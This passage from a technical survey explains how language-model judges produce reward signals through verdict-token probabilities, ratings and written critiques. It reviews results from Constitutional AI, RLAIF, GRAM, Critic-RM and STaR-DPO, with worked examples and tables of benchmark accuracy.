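| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | first (94%) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | second (99%) | 62.7% |

The direction of the bias differs between models of the same family, so a developer cannot correct for it with a fixed discount on the first answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias is one reason why the smaller judges agree less with people, and a rough calculation supports this. If the averaged verdicts matched people's choices on only half of the position-driven pairs, the three models would have matched them on about 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs. Most of the smallest model's gap in agreement would then come from the position-driven pairs, on which it gave no usable verdict.

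### From a preference to a reward

A preference probability is enough to label a pair. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, and Mahan and colleagues obtain one by comparing every new response with the same comparison answer, $y_0$. This can be an answer that a person wrote or a sample from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) = \log \frac{P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}.$$

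The term $r(x,y_0)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so one can set it to zero. If the longer ocean answer is $y_0$, the dolphin answer gets a reward of 0.41 from the original order alone and 0.10 after averaging. In a single order, the normalisation cancels because the log-odds equal $\log 0.42 - \log 0.28$. The reward is again a difference between two log-likelihoods, but of verdicts instead of responses.

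Mahan and colleagues point out that a judge of this kind is more general than a Bradley–Terry model, because it doesn't have to give each response a fixed score and so can have circular preferences. When the verdicts are used as rewards, fixing $y_0$ gives each response one number, but a judge with circular preferences may rank the same responses differently if $y_0$ changes.

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan et al., 2025) has the model write a comparison answer and uses the preference probability, averaged over both orders, as the reward. Using the probability instead of the log-odds matters mostly near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, although the probability rises by only 0.009. Log-odds therefore magnify differences between nearly certain verdicts, which are often the least trustworthy. A reward that stays between 0 and 1 is safer for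 a judge whose probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1.

### Judging one response at a time

The other form of the question concerns a single response. The judge sees the prompt and one answer, reads "Is this response good?", and the score is

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\pi(\text{Yes})}{\pi(\text{Yes})+\pi(\text{No})}.$$

If the dolphin answer gets 0.70 and the longer one 0.65, their log-odds are 0.85 and 0.62, and the difference of 0.23 corresponds to a preference of about 56% for the dolphin answer. Scoring each response separately avoids having to swap the order or choose a comparison answer. Eight responses take 8 runs of the judge, against 16 for comparing each with a fixed answer in both orders and 56 for comparing every pair in both orders. But the judge has to apply the same standard to all the responses without seeing them side by side, and two good answers may both get 0.99.

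A finer scale leaves more room between good answers. Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and took the average of the ratings, each weighted by its probability:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y).$$

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8 for the dolphin answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the longer one. The probability-weighted average ratings are 6.9 and 6.7. A program that used only the most probable rating would score both answers 7.

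### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) brought verdict probabilities into chatbot training as labels. The aim was to train an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote 16 short principles, and a language model applied them. For each comparison, the model read a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. A program then normalised the probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B) to produce the label.

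Bai and colleagues first checked whether language models could judge such pairs. Models already reached well over 90% accuracy on 221 older comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Some of these pair an evasive answer with one that is both harmless and helpful. They used all 438 to compare the verdicts of language models with up to 52 billion parameters to those of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

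The trained preference models were still ahead, but the verdicts improved with model size, and the larger models gave significantly better verdicts when they reasoned step by step before choosing. Bai and colleagues concluded from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters would compete with preference models trained on human feedback. They were extrapolating from a small test of their own, but the results led them to try the verdicts as training data.

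They generated 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. A preference model trained on the mixture then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, so the verdict token itself was never the reward. Its probability became a soft label. For a label $p$ and a score difference $d$ between the two responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d),$$

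which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$. A label of 0.60 asks for a difference of 0.41. A hard label of 1 asks for a difference without limit.

Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and Bai and colleagues think this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. A judge is calibrated if the answers it assigns a probability of 0.7 are the better ones about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. A judge that always assigns 0.55 to the better answer has perfect pairwise accuracy but is badly calibrated.

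Step-by-step reasoning made the probabilities poorly calibrated. The reasoning usually ended by stating which option was better, so the probability of the verdict token that followed was close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. With the narrower range, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.60, and the corresponding score difference shrinks from 4.6 to 0.41. Nearly all the labels are then 0.40 or 0.60, so they record which response was preferred but not how strongly.

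Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than assistants trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm. The version that used reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without it. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the human-feedback assistants because the workers had instructions to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, while the older human labels probably rewarded evasion.

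### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI mixed the two kinds of label, so it could not show how AI labels compare with human ones. Lee and colleagues ran that comparison. They labelled pairs with PaLM 2 L, trained a reward model on the soft labels, and used it to train a PaLM 2 XS model. A parallel run used human labels. People then compared the results with each other and with the model before reinforcement learning:

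| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | Before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the earlier model | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the earlier model | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators liked the two models equally well on the first two tasks. Both models wrote longer summaries than the earlier model, and correcting for length lowered their win rates on summaries to 59% and 61%. AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human labelling, at an estimated $0.06 per pair against $0.67.

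With the best prompt, the judge's labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs that a human labeller had ranked with high confidence, which are probably easier.

Having the model reason before giving its verdict brought small gains. With a short prompt, agreement rose from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmlessness. With detailed instructions, it rose by 0.6 points on summaries and barely changed on the other two tasks. Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly lowered agreement, which fell to 69.8% on summaries with eight examples.

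In another comparison, the labels that agreed better with human ones produced a better final model but a less accurate reward model. Labels from detailed instructions with reasoning agreed with human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, against 76.1% for labels from the short prompt. Evaluators preferred the summaries of the model trained with the detailed-instruction labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the correction for length. The reward model trained on those labels ordered 74.2% of held-out pairs correctly, against 77.9% for the one trained on labels from the short prompt.

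Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and using the 1-to-10 rating directly as the reward, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a run in which the same judge had labelled pairs for a reward model, or 56% of the time after the length correction. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and that a fixed reward model becomes outdated as the responses of the model being trained change. Position bias may also contribute, because PaLM 2 XS, the smallest judge, picked by position on more than half of the pairs, and position can't affect the rating of a single response.

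According to Lambert, developers later used the same judging setup to evaluate models and, more recently, to reward answers based on written rubrics in fields where no program can check them.

### Training the verdict token

The judges in these experiments had no training on preference pairs. Without it, a small model may do little better than chance. In a test by Mahan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was right on only 52% of held-out chat pairs. One can train such a model on pairs with the ordinary next-token loss, which is $-\log \pi(\text{A} \mid x, y_a, y_b)$ when A is the chosen response.

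Wang, Gan and colleagues show that this is the Bradley–Terry loss in another form. Let $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ be the logits of the two letters. If these are the only permitted tokens, the probability of "A" is $\sigma(Z_a - Z_b)$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(Z_a - Z_b)$. The logits take the place of the two scores, but the model computes each logit from a text that contains both responses, so neither logit is a score of one response alone, and each can change when the order of the responses changes.

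This loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, so training pushes the verdicts towards 0 and 1. Label smoothing counteracts this by treating the recorded label as right with probability $1-\epsilon$ instead of 1. Since $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-d) = -\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon d, \qquad d = Z_a - Z_b.$$

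The added term penalises large gaps. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value used in *GRAM*, the loss is smallest when the verdict probability is 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. Clamping near-certain labels to 0.60, as Constitutional AI does, is equivalent to label smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.4$.

*GRAM* also adds a stage before the preference training. The model first learns to write both responses to a prompt, one after the other, from pairs with the preference labels removed. This is meant to teach it how responses relate to prompts and to each other without needing labeled data. It then learns to name the better response. Wang, Gan and colleagues used 400,000 pairs for each stage.

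They compared the full method with a scalar-head model and an ordinary verdict model, each trained on the same preference data. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, the full method beat the scalar head by 11.0 points on RewardBench and the ordinary verdict model by 5.1, so the verdict form alone accounts for a lead of about 6 points over the scalar head. In a preliminary experiment on held-out pairs from the training source, however, the scalar head was ahead.

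Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the verdict model overfits less because processing two responses and an instruction at once is a harder task. A simpler possible explanation is that the verdict model receives both responses of a pair at test time, while the scalar head scores each one separately. Razin and colleagues found that a "Yes" probability for single responses did about as well as a scalar head on new wording, which fits the view that having both responses as input matters more than reading a verdict token. Neither experiment directly separates the two effects.

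### Using the whole distribution

Many programs that use a language model as a judge keep only the verdict it writes and discard the probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the loss by comparing the most probable verdict with the probability-weighted average. It tested four judges, from GPT-4o down to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a smaller set of chat comparisons. The judges rated responses from 1 to 9 or named the better of two.

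The average rating was more accurate than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from ties. When Llama 3.1 8B rated responses one at a time, its most probable ratings tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the averages picked the right response 69% of the time, counting a tie as 50%. GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs, and its averages were right on 72% of those. The small differences in probability that are lost in a written rating are informative, even in models not trained to produce them.

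*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) turns the distribution over ratings into something one can train. It treats the ratings of the two responses as independent random draws and maximises the probability that the chosen response's rating is higher:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x,y^+) \sum_{t<s} P(t \mid x,y^-).$$

With the ratings invented above for the ocean answers, the dolphin answer is higher with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.38$, lower with probability 0.23, and tied with probability 0.39. Ties count against the model, so training pushes the two distributions apart, towards the top and bottom of the scale. This makes the ranking clearer but makes a rating a poor measure of absolute quality. The proposed correction adds labels of good, normal or bad, and rewards the model for keeping its ratings in the matching part of the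 scale.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the basic method averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter scalar-head model and 69.9% for a model of the same size that writes critiques. The starting models and training data also differ, so using a distribution may not explain the whole lead. Adding the quality labels barely changed the average, which was 73.9%.

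### Whether reasoning first harms the score

The near-certain verdicts that Bai and colleagues had to clamp also appear in the measurements by Wang, Zhang and Choi. In every setting they report, the distribution was narrower when the judge wrote a brief explanation first. With the options placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench fell from 0.065 to 0.002, which leaves almost nothing but the verdict itself. The effect on accuracy depends on the question. These are the accuracies in per cent on RewardBench, using the average of the distribution:

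| Judge | Rating one response: direct | Rating one response: after reasoning | Naming the better one: direct | Naming the better one: after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 72.7 | 68.6 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 63.8 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.8 | 69.7 |

Reasoning made the ratings worse for all four judges, by 7 to 11 points for the small ones. In pairwise verdicts, it helped the small judges but slightly hurt GPT-4o. Wang, Zhang and Choi think that comparing two answers in one step is too hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information it causes.

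The narrowing appears to cause most of the harm to ratings. Removing reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the weighted average, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most probable rating. If the explanations had only misled the judges, the most probable ratings should have lost about as much accuracy as the weighted averages. Training a judge to write critiques does not necessarily prevent the harm. Prometheus 2 comes from a family of models trained to write critiques, and its ratings lost the most accuracy. The explanations in this experiment were brief, however, so judges that reason at greater length may behave differently.

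A single explanation can hide a judge's uncertainty. Suppose 60% of the explanations a judge generates favor the dolphin answer, and the probability of a verdict for that answer is 0.99 after an explanation that favors it and 0.01 after one that doesn't. The average probability over many explanations is about 0.60, which reflects the judge's uncertainty. A single explanation gives log-odds of +4.6 or −4.6, while the average gives +0.4. A reward based on one explanation is therefore much too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign 40% of the time.

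Averaging over several sampled explanations should therefore repair the score, but the evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues gained a little accuracy by averaging over five. For Lee and colleagues, agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% with the single most probable explanation to 76.2% with 16 samples at low randomness, and to 72.8% at high randomness. They suspect that randomly sampled explanations are worse, and in one of their examples the sampled explanation attributes a mistake to the wrong summary.

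Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, replace the plain average with a learned one. Prompted models gave coarse and imprecise numbers on their tasks, which include grading essays and locating the first error in a mathematical solution. They therefore had the model reason to three separate scores and trained a small network to combine them, using the scores and their spread. Together with automatic prompt improvement, this raised performance by up to 65% over their baselines. The method needs examples with known scores, which preference pairs do not provide.

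## Critiques written before the score

A judge can write an assessment of the responses before anyone reads off its score. The critique joins the text that the model processes, so it can change every hidden representation and probability that comes after it. With a scalar head, the score becomes

$$r(x,y,c) = \langle u, h_{x,y,c} \rangle,$$

where $c$ is the critique and $h_{x,y,c}$ is the representation at its last token. With a verdict token, the score is the probability $\pi(\text{A} \mid x, y_a, y_b, c)$, normalised over the permitted verdicts as before.

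Since the model samples the critique, one can average the score over $N$ critiques:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y,c_i).$$

### What a critique can add

A scalar head without a critique must compute its score in one pass through the network. For the longer ocean answer, the network must have counted the animals and compared the count with the prompt by the time it processes the final full stop. Writing a critique of 150 tokens takes about 150 further passes, and each can use the tokens already written. A critique can also go through the prompt's requirements one at a time.

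The critiques that Mahan and colleagues print for the ocean pair show how this can succeed or fail. The judge without special training noted that A names two animals and B names more, and counted the extra one in B's favor. Its instructions listed depth and level of detail among the things to consider. The trained judge first criticised A for lacking detail, then pointed out that the question asks for two species and B names three, and correctly chose A on that basis.

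A flawed critique can make the score wrong too. Suppose a judge is right on 75% of pairs without critiques, on 95% after a sound critique and on 10% after a flawed one. If 70% of its critiques are sound, its accuracy with critiques is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10$, or 69.5%, which is lower than its accuracy without them. Critiques help this judge only if more than about 76% of them are sound.

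The effect of a critique also depends on which model writes it. If the judge writes the critique, this adds computation but no new information about the responses. A stronger model's critique also adds information from that model, so an improvement in accuracy may have little to do with reasoning.

### Critiques from another model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used the simplest design. They had a language model write a short critique of each response separately, appended the critique to the response and trained a scalar head on the result. They used a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin for preference strength. The same language model wrote the critiques at test time.

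The training data were 5,000 conversations, each with two responses and one person's preference. Ye and colleagues tried six critique writers and three starting models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in per cent, as a plain average of the benchmark's four categories:

| Critique writer | Llama 2 7B (base) | Command 35B (base) | Command R 35B (preference-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
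| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raise the average by 8 points for the first model and 11 for the second. (Ye and colleagues report gains of 16 and 14 points, but these do not follow from their per-category figures.) The weakest writer's critiques lower accuracy for the smallest model. For Command R, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, critiques from five of the six writers lower the scores, and GPT-4 Turbo's add less than a point.

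All these models had very little training data. On the chat category, the two base models without critiques were right on only 20% and 25% of pairs, far below chance, while a model trained on 10,000 pairs reached about 91%. Ye and colleagues also trained the 35-billion-parameter base model on up to 200,000 pairs. Training on 5,000 pairs with Command R+'s critiques made it about as accurate as training on 90,000 pairs without critiques. At 200,000 pairs, the models with and without critiques were about equally accurate overall, although critiques still helped with reasoning and trick questions.

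They estimate that one high-quality critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. But this estimate is based on critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, which must also write a new critique for every response the finished reward model scores. A developer who can afford that could also ask GPT-4 Turbo to judge the responses directly.

Ye and colleagues considered this objection and asked Command R+ to rate the test responses directly, from 0 to 10. It rated the right response higher in only 7% of reasoning pairs, or 37% when it wrote a critique first. The base models that read its critiques were right on 70% to 81%. But 7% is so far below chance that most of the ratings were probably ties, which counted as errors. A verdict probability or an average rating would have been a fairer comparison.

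### Scalar heads that write their own critiques

A reward model that can write the critiques itself no longer depends on another model at scoring time. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept the part of the network that predicts tokens and added a scalar head beside it. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and had Llama 3 8B write two responses to each. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B chose the better response and critiqued both.

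Training had three steps. The model first learned to imitate the large model's critiques. It then wrote its own critiques of all the training responses, which replaced the originals. Finally, it trained on these with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+) - r(x,y^-,c^-)\big) - \lambda\big[\log\pi(c^+ \mid x,y^+) + \log\pi(c^- \mid x,y^-)\big].$$

The first term trains the scores. The second keeps the model able to write critiques, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

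The replacement step turned out to be essential. Ankner and colleagues also trained versions whose scalar head learned from the large model's critiques but had to use its own at test time. These are the differences in percentage points from an ordinary scalar head:

| Critiques used to train the head | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best of 16, 8B | Best of 16, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
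| The large model's | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

The last two columns show how often the response that the reward model picks from 16 candidates beats one by Llama 3.1 70B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. A head trained on the large model's critiques picks worse responses than a head that uses no critiques, probably because it learned to rely on critiques that were better than the ones it later receives.

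Self-written critiques help much less when the score is used to pick a response than they do on RewardBench. Extra computation is also not the only source of the gains, because the critique-writing model learned from the 405B model's explanations as well as its preferences, while the ordinary scalar head learned only from the preferences. The 405B model also judged the ArenaHard responses, which may favor a reward model that has learned its standards.

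Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, generated critiques without a stronger teacher model. Their method, Critic-RM, starts from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which writes ten critiques of each training response, each ending with a rating from 1 to 10. The method discards a pair if the chosen response's average rating is not higher than the rejected one's. The same model then either summarises the remaining critiques or rates them and keeps the best two.

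A model benefits from training on many critiques over several passes through the data, but reward models tend to overfit after one pass. Critic-RM therefore trains only on critiques in the first pass. In the second, the weight of the critique loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the weight of the preference loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Keeping the weights constant or reversing the order lowered accuracy.

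Yu and colleagues also retrained the two earlier designs from the same starting model and preference pairs, which makes theirs the best available comparison of the three. These are accuracies on RewardBench in per cent:

| Method | Chat | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head without critiques | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Appended critiques | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
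| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, best critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, average over 32 critiques | 97.2 | 80.0 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 91.0 |

Critique-out-Loud gains only 1.2 points here, compared with the 5.8 points that Ankner and colleagues found at the same model size. The starting model may explain the difference. Ankner and colleagues started with base models, while Yu and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned model. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that critiques help instruction-tuned models less.

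Critic-RM scores 4.1 points higher than the ordinary scalar head, and more than half of that gain comes from the safety category. It also leads on preference data from other sources. On CrossEval, which tests single skills and combinations such as tool use with coding, it averages 74.7%, compared with 70.1% for the scalar head and 72.0% for Critique-out-Loud. When trained on 10% of the preference data, it outperforms a scalar head trained on all of it.

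Accuracy fell noticeably without filtering. But the filter keeps only the pairs that the model already judges correctly on average, a drawback that the benchmark may not measure. If the longer ocean answer scores higher than the dolphin answer with the model's critiques, the filter discards the pair, even though preference data could correct this kind of mistake.

### Critiques before a verdict token

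A judge that ends with a verdict token does not need a scalar head, because it can learn the critique and the verdict as one text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this design for mathematics. The model is given one solution, writes a critique and ends with a token that marks the solution as correct or incorrect. The token's probability is the score, and training uses the ordinary next-token loss. Mahan and colleagues report similar benefits from reasoning and from sampling several critiques, but they say that *Generative Verifiers* needs complete reference solutions during training. That limits it to problems with written solutions, and Yu and colleagues note that it is hard to transfer to questions without a single right answer.

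Mahan and colleagues needed only preference labels. Their judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reads both responses, writes a critique $c$ and names a winner $v$. They sampled a critique and a verdict for each training pair and checked the verdict against the label. One version of the judge learned to imitate only the critiques that led to a correct verdict, with the loss

$$-\log \pi(c, v \mid x, y_a, y_b) = -\log\pi(c \mid x,y_a,y_b) - \log\pi(v \mid x,y_a,y_b,c).$$

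Earlier work had used this approach, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), to train models on reasoning problems. It does not use the failed critiques. Another version, STaR-DPO, applies the DPO loss to two critiques of the same pair, with the one that reached the correct verdict as the chosen response and the one that reached the incorrect verdict as the rejected response. Training ran in three rounds, each using a new third of the data and critiques from the latest model.

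For comparison, Mahan and colleagues trained several scorers that write no critique: a scalar head, a judge that outputs only a verdict token, and PairRM, an earlier model that compares two responses directly. They ran the whole experiment once with UltraFeedback and once with UltraInteract. The accuracies are in per cent, and those for critique-writing judges are majority votes over 32 critiques:

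| Judge | UltraFeedback, held-out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held-out | RewardBench reasoning after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.25 | 60.6 | – | – |
| Untrained, critique first | 67.75 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Trained without critiques (best) | 73–74 | 78.9 | about 94 | 70.8 |
| Imitation of successful critiques | 67.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | – |
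| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

The untrained judge's direct verdicts on chat pairs were close to guessing. Asking it for a critique improved them greatly, but it still trailed the trained scorers by about six points on UltraFeedback. Training on successful critiques did not close that gap. The model had written those critiques itself, so imitating them may have taught it little. STaR-DPO, which also learns which critiques lead to errors, caught up with the trained scorers.

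On held-out pairs from the training source, critiques gave no advantage after training. STaR-DPO matched the other trained scorers on UltraFeedback and trailed them by about four points on UltraInteract. A developer whose new data will resemble the training data therefore has little reason to use critiques.

The results were different on unfamiliar pairs. After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, and the best scorer without critiques scored 70.8%. The untrained judge scored 76.6%, also beating that scorer, and the scalar head did worse than chance. The scorers without critiques had apparently learned features of UltraInteract that were useless or misleading on other data.

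RewardBench's mathematics pairs may exaggerate this gap because they include human-written solutions, which put a scorer that has learned to favor the style of machine-written ones at a disadvantage. A judge that works through the solution is less likely to be misled by style. This would be a real advantage, but perhaps one smaller than 16 points on pairs whose solutions are similar in style.

When STaR-DPO was trained on UltraFeedback, its lead on RewardBench came mostly from safety, where it scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best scorer without critiques. It was about level with the verdict-only judge on the other categories. Critic-RM's largest gain was also in safety. Stating what a request asks for may be particularly helpful in deciding whether a model should have refused it. After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO lost some general ability, scoring 75.0% on RewardBench's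 other categories, compared with 78.0% for the untrained judge.

### Borrowed critiques

It seems natural to train a small judge on critiques by a better one. Mahan and colleagues tried this with the imitation loss. They took the critiques for the first round from different models, then let the judge continue with two rounds of its own. In a separate experiment, a model learned in every round from critiques whose writer knew which response had won and had to explain why. The table shows accuracy in per cent after the first and third rounds:

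| Source of critiques | UltraFeedback, first → third round | RewardBench, first → third round |
|---|---|---|
| The 8B judge itself | 68.6 → 67.4 | 77.3 → 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, then the judge itself | 70.5 → 69.6 | 77.1 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4, then the judge itself | 62.9 → 71.7 | 69.6 → 78.3 |
| A writer who knew the answer, all rounds | 73.1 → 73.2 | 75.8 → 69.5 |

Training the judge to imitate GPT-4's critiques made it worse than the untrained judge. Using more of these critiques did not help, as a judge trained entirely on them scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. Two rounds of training with the judge's own critiques reversed the decline and produced the best RewardBench score in the table.

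Mahan and colleagues suggest that the borrowed critiques are too unlike what the judge would write itself. It can imitate them on familiar prompts, but on new ones it writes critiques unlike any it saw in training. Ankner and colleagues found a similar failure when their scalar head learned from another model's critiques. Training on self-written critiques does not fully solve the problem. The judge that started from the 70B model's critiques lost almost 14 points on RewardBench during the two rounds in which it used its own.

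After training on critiques by a writer who knew the answer, the judge ranked familiar pairs as well as it did with any other method, but its accuracy elsewhere fell with every round. The gap was even wider after training on UltraInteract, where the judge scored 90.8% on held-out pairs and 58.2% on RewardBench. Besides the mismatch in style, another possible explanation is that such critiques show how to defend a known verdict but not how to reach one. At test time the judge isn't given the verdict, so it has to guess one from surface features before it can write the defence.

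### Human justifications

Human explanations might seem the best training material of all. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected them from several annotators per pair, who each chose the better response and wrote down why. After removing pairs on which annotators disagreed, they had 6,766 for training. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in several ways on the same pairs. These are accuracies on RewardBench in per cent:

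| What the model learns to output | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification, then the verdict | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| A statement of the verdict without the elaboration | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Only the number of the better response | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| A scalar score (Bradley–Terry) | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |

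Removing the justifications raised overall accuracy by almost 2 points. The scalar head did better still, reaching 92.7% with a loss that gave more weight to strong preferences. Justifications helped only on difficult chat, the category closest to what the annotators had judged, and hurt most on mathematics and code. Without this training, the same model scored 84.0% as a judge.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses in text is harder than scoring each one, and that the model can learn implicitly why a response is better. They also warn that the dataset is small and the justifications are free-form. Results from Mahan and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that human justifications are unlike what the model would write. The finding is therefore evidence against training on human explanations, but much weaker evidence against training on critiques that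 a model writes and that are then checked against a label.

### Voting and its cost

In Mahan and colleagues' main comparison, the critique-writing judges judged every pair 32 times. A vote across critiques also gives a graded score. If $k$ of $N$ critiques favor a response, $k/N$ estimates the preference probability, and its log-odds are $\log(k/(N-k))$. With 24 of 32 votes, the dolphin answer gets a probability of 0.75 and a reward of 1.10. A unanimous vote would make the log-odds infinite, so a developer has to cap the reward or use the vote share instead.

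The table compares STaR-DPO's accuracy in per cent with one critique and with 32, after the last round of training:

| Training data | Test pairs | One critique | Vote over 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| UltraInteract | UltraInteract | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench | 74.4 | 79.2 |

The gains from voting are modest for 32 times the work. If each critique were right with probability 0.72 on every pair, independently of the others, a vote over 32 would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73.6%, so most errors must come from pairs on which the majority of critiques are wrong. Voting averages out random differences between critiques, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them repeat, such as a preference for detail.

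Averaging helped scalar heads even less. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores over up to 16 critiques, which improved accuracy only on reasoning, by 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. When they grouped the reasoning pairs by length, accuracy rose consistently only for responses of one or two sentences, and for longer ones it declined beyond eight critiques. Averaging did not improve the selection of responses on ArenaHard. Averaging over 32 critiques raised the better version of Critic-RM by half a point overall.

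The compute needed for critiques matters most in reinforcement learning. If a critique has 200 tokens, a vote over 32 critiques requires generating 6,400 tokens per comparison. A GRPO group of eight responses, each compared with a fixed answer, requires about 51,000, or twice as many if the judge sees both orders. A scalar head scores the same eight responses in eight passes without generating any text. A single critique seems to keep most of the benefit on new tasks. On RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO scores 79.2% with one critique, still slightly above the 78.9% of the best scorer without critiques.

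### Whether the critique causes the verdict

A critique is faithful if its reasons led to the verdict. The judge might instead favor one response as soon as it has processed the pair, then write reasons that fit. The judge could be equally accurate either way, but only a faithful critique shows a developer what the score rewards.

A verdict token almost always depends on the critique in a trivial sense, because critiques tend to end by naming the better response, as in Constitutional AI, and the verdict repeats the name. Substituting a critique that names the other response would probably reverse most judges' verdicts, but this would show only that they can copy. A better test is to change one of the reasons in the critique. In the trained judge's critique of the ocean pair, one could write that B names two species instead of three, delete the conclusion and let the judge finish. If it still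 chose the dolphin answer, the count would not have decided the verdict.

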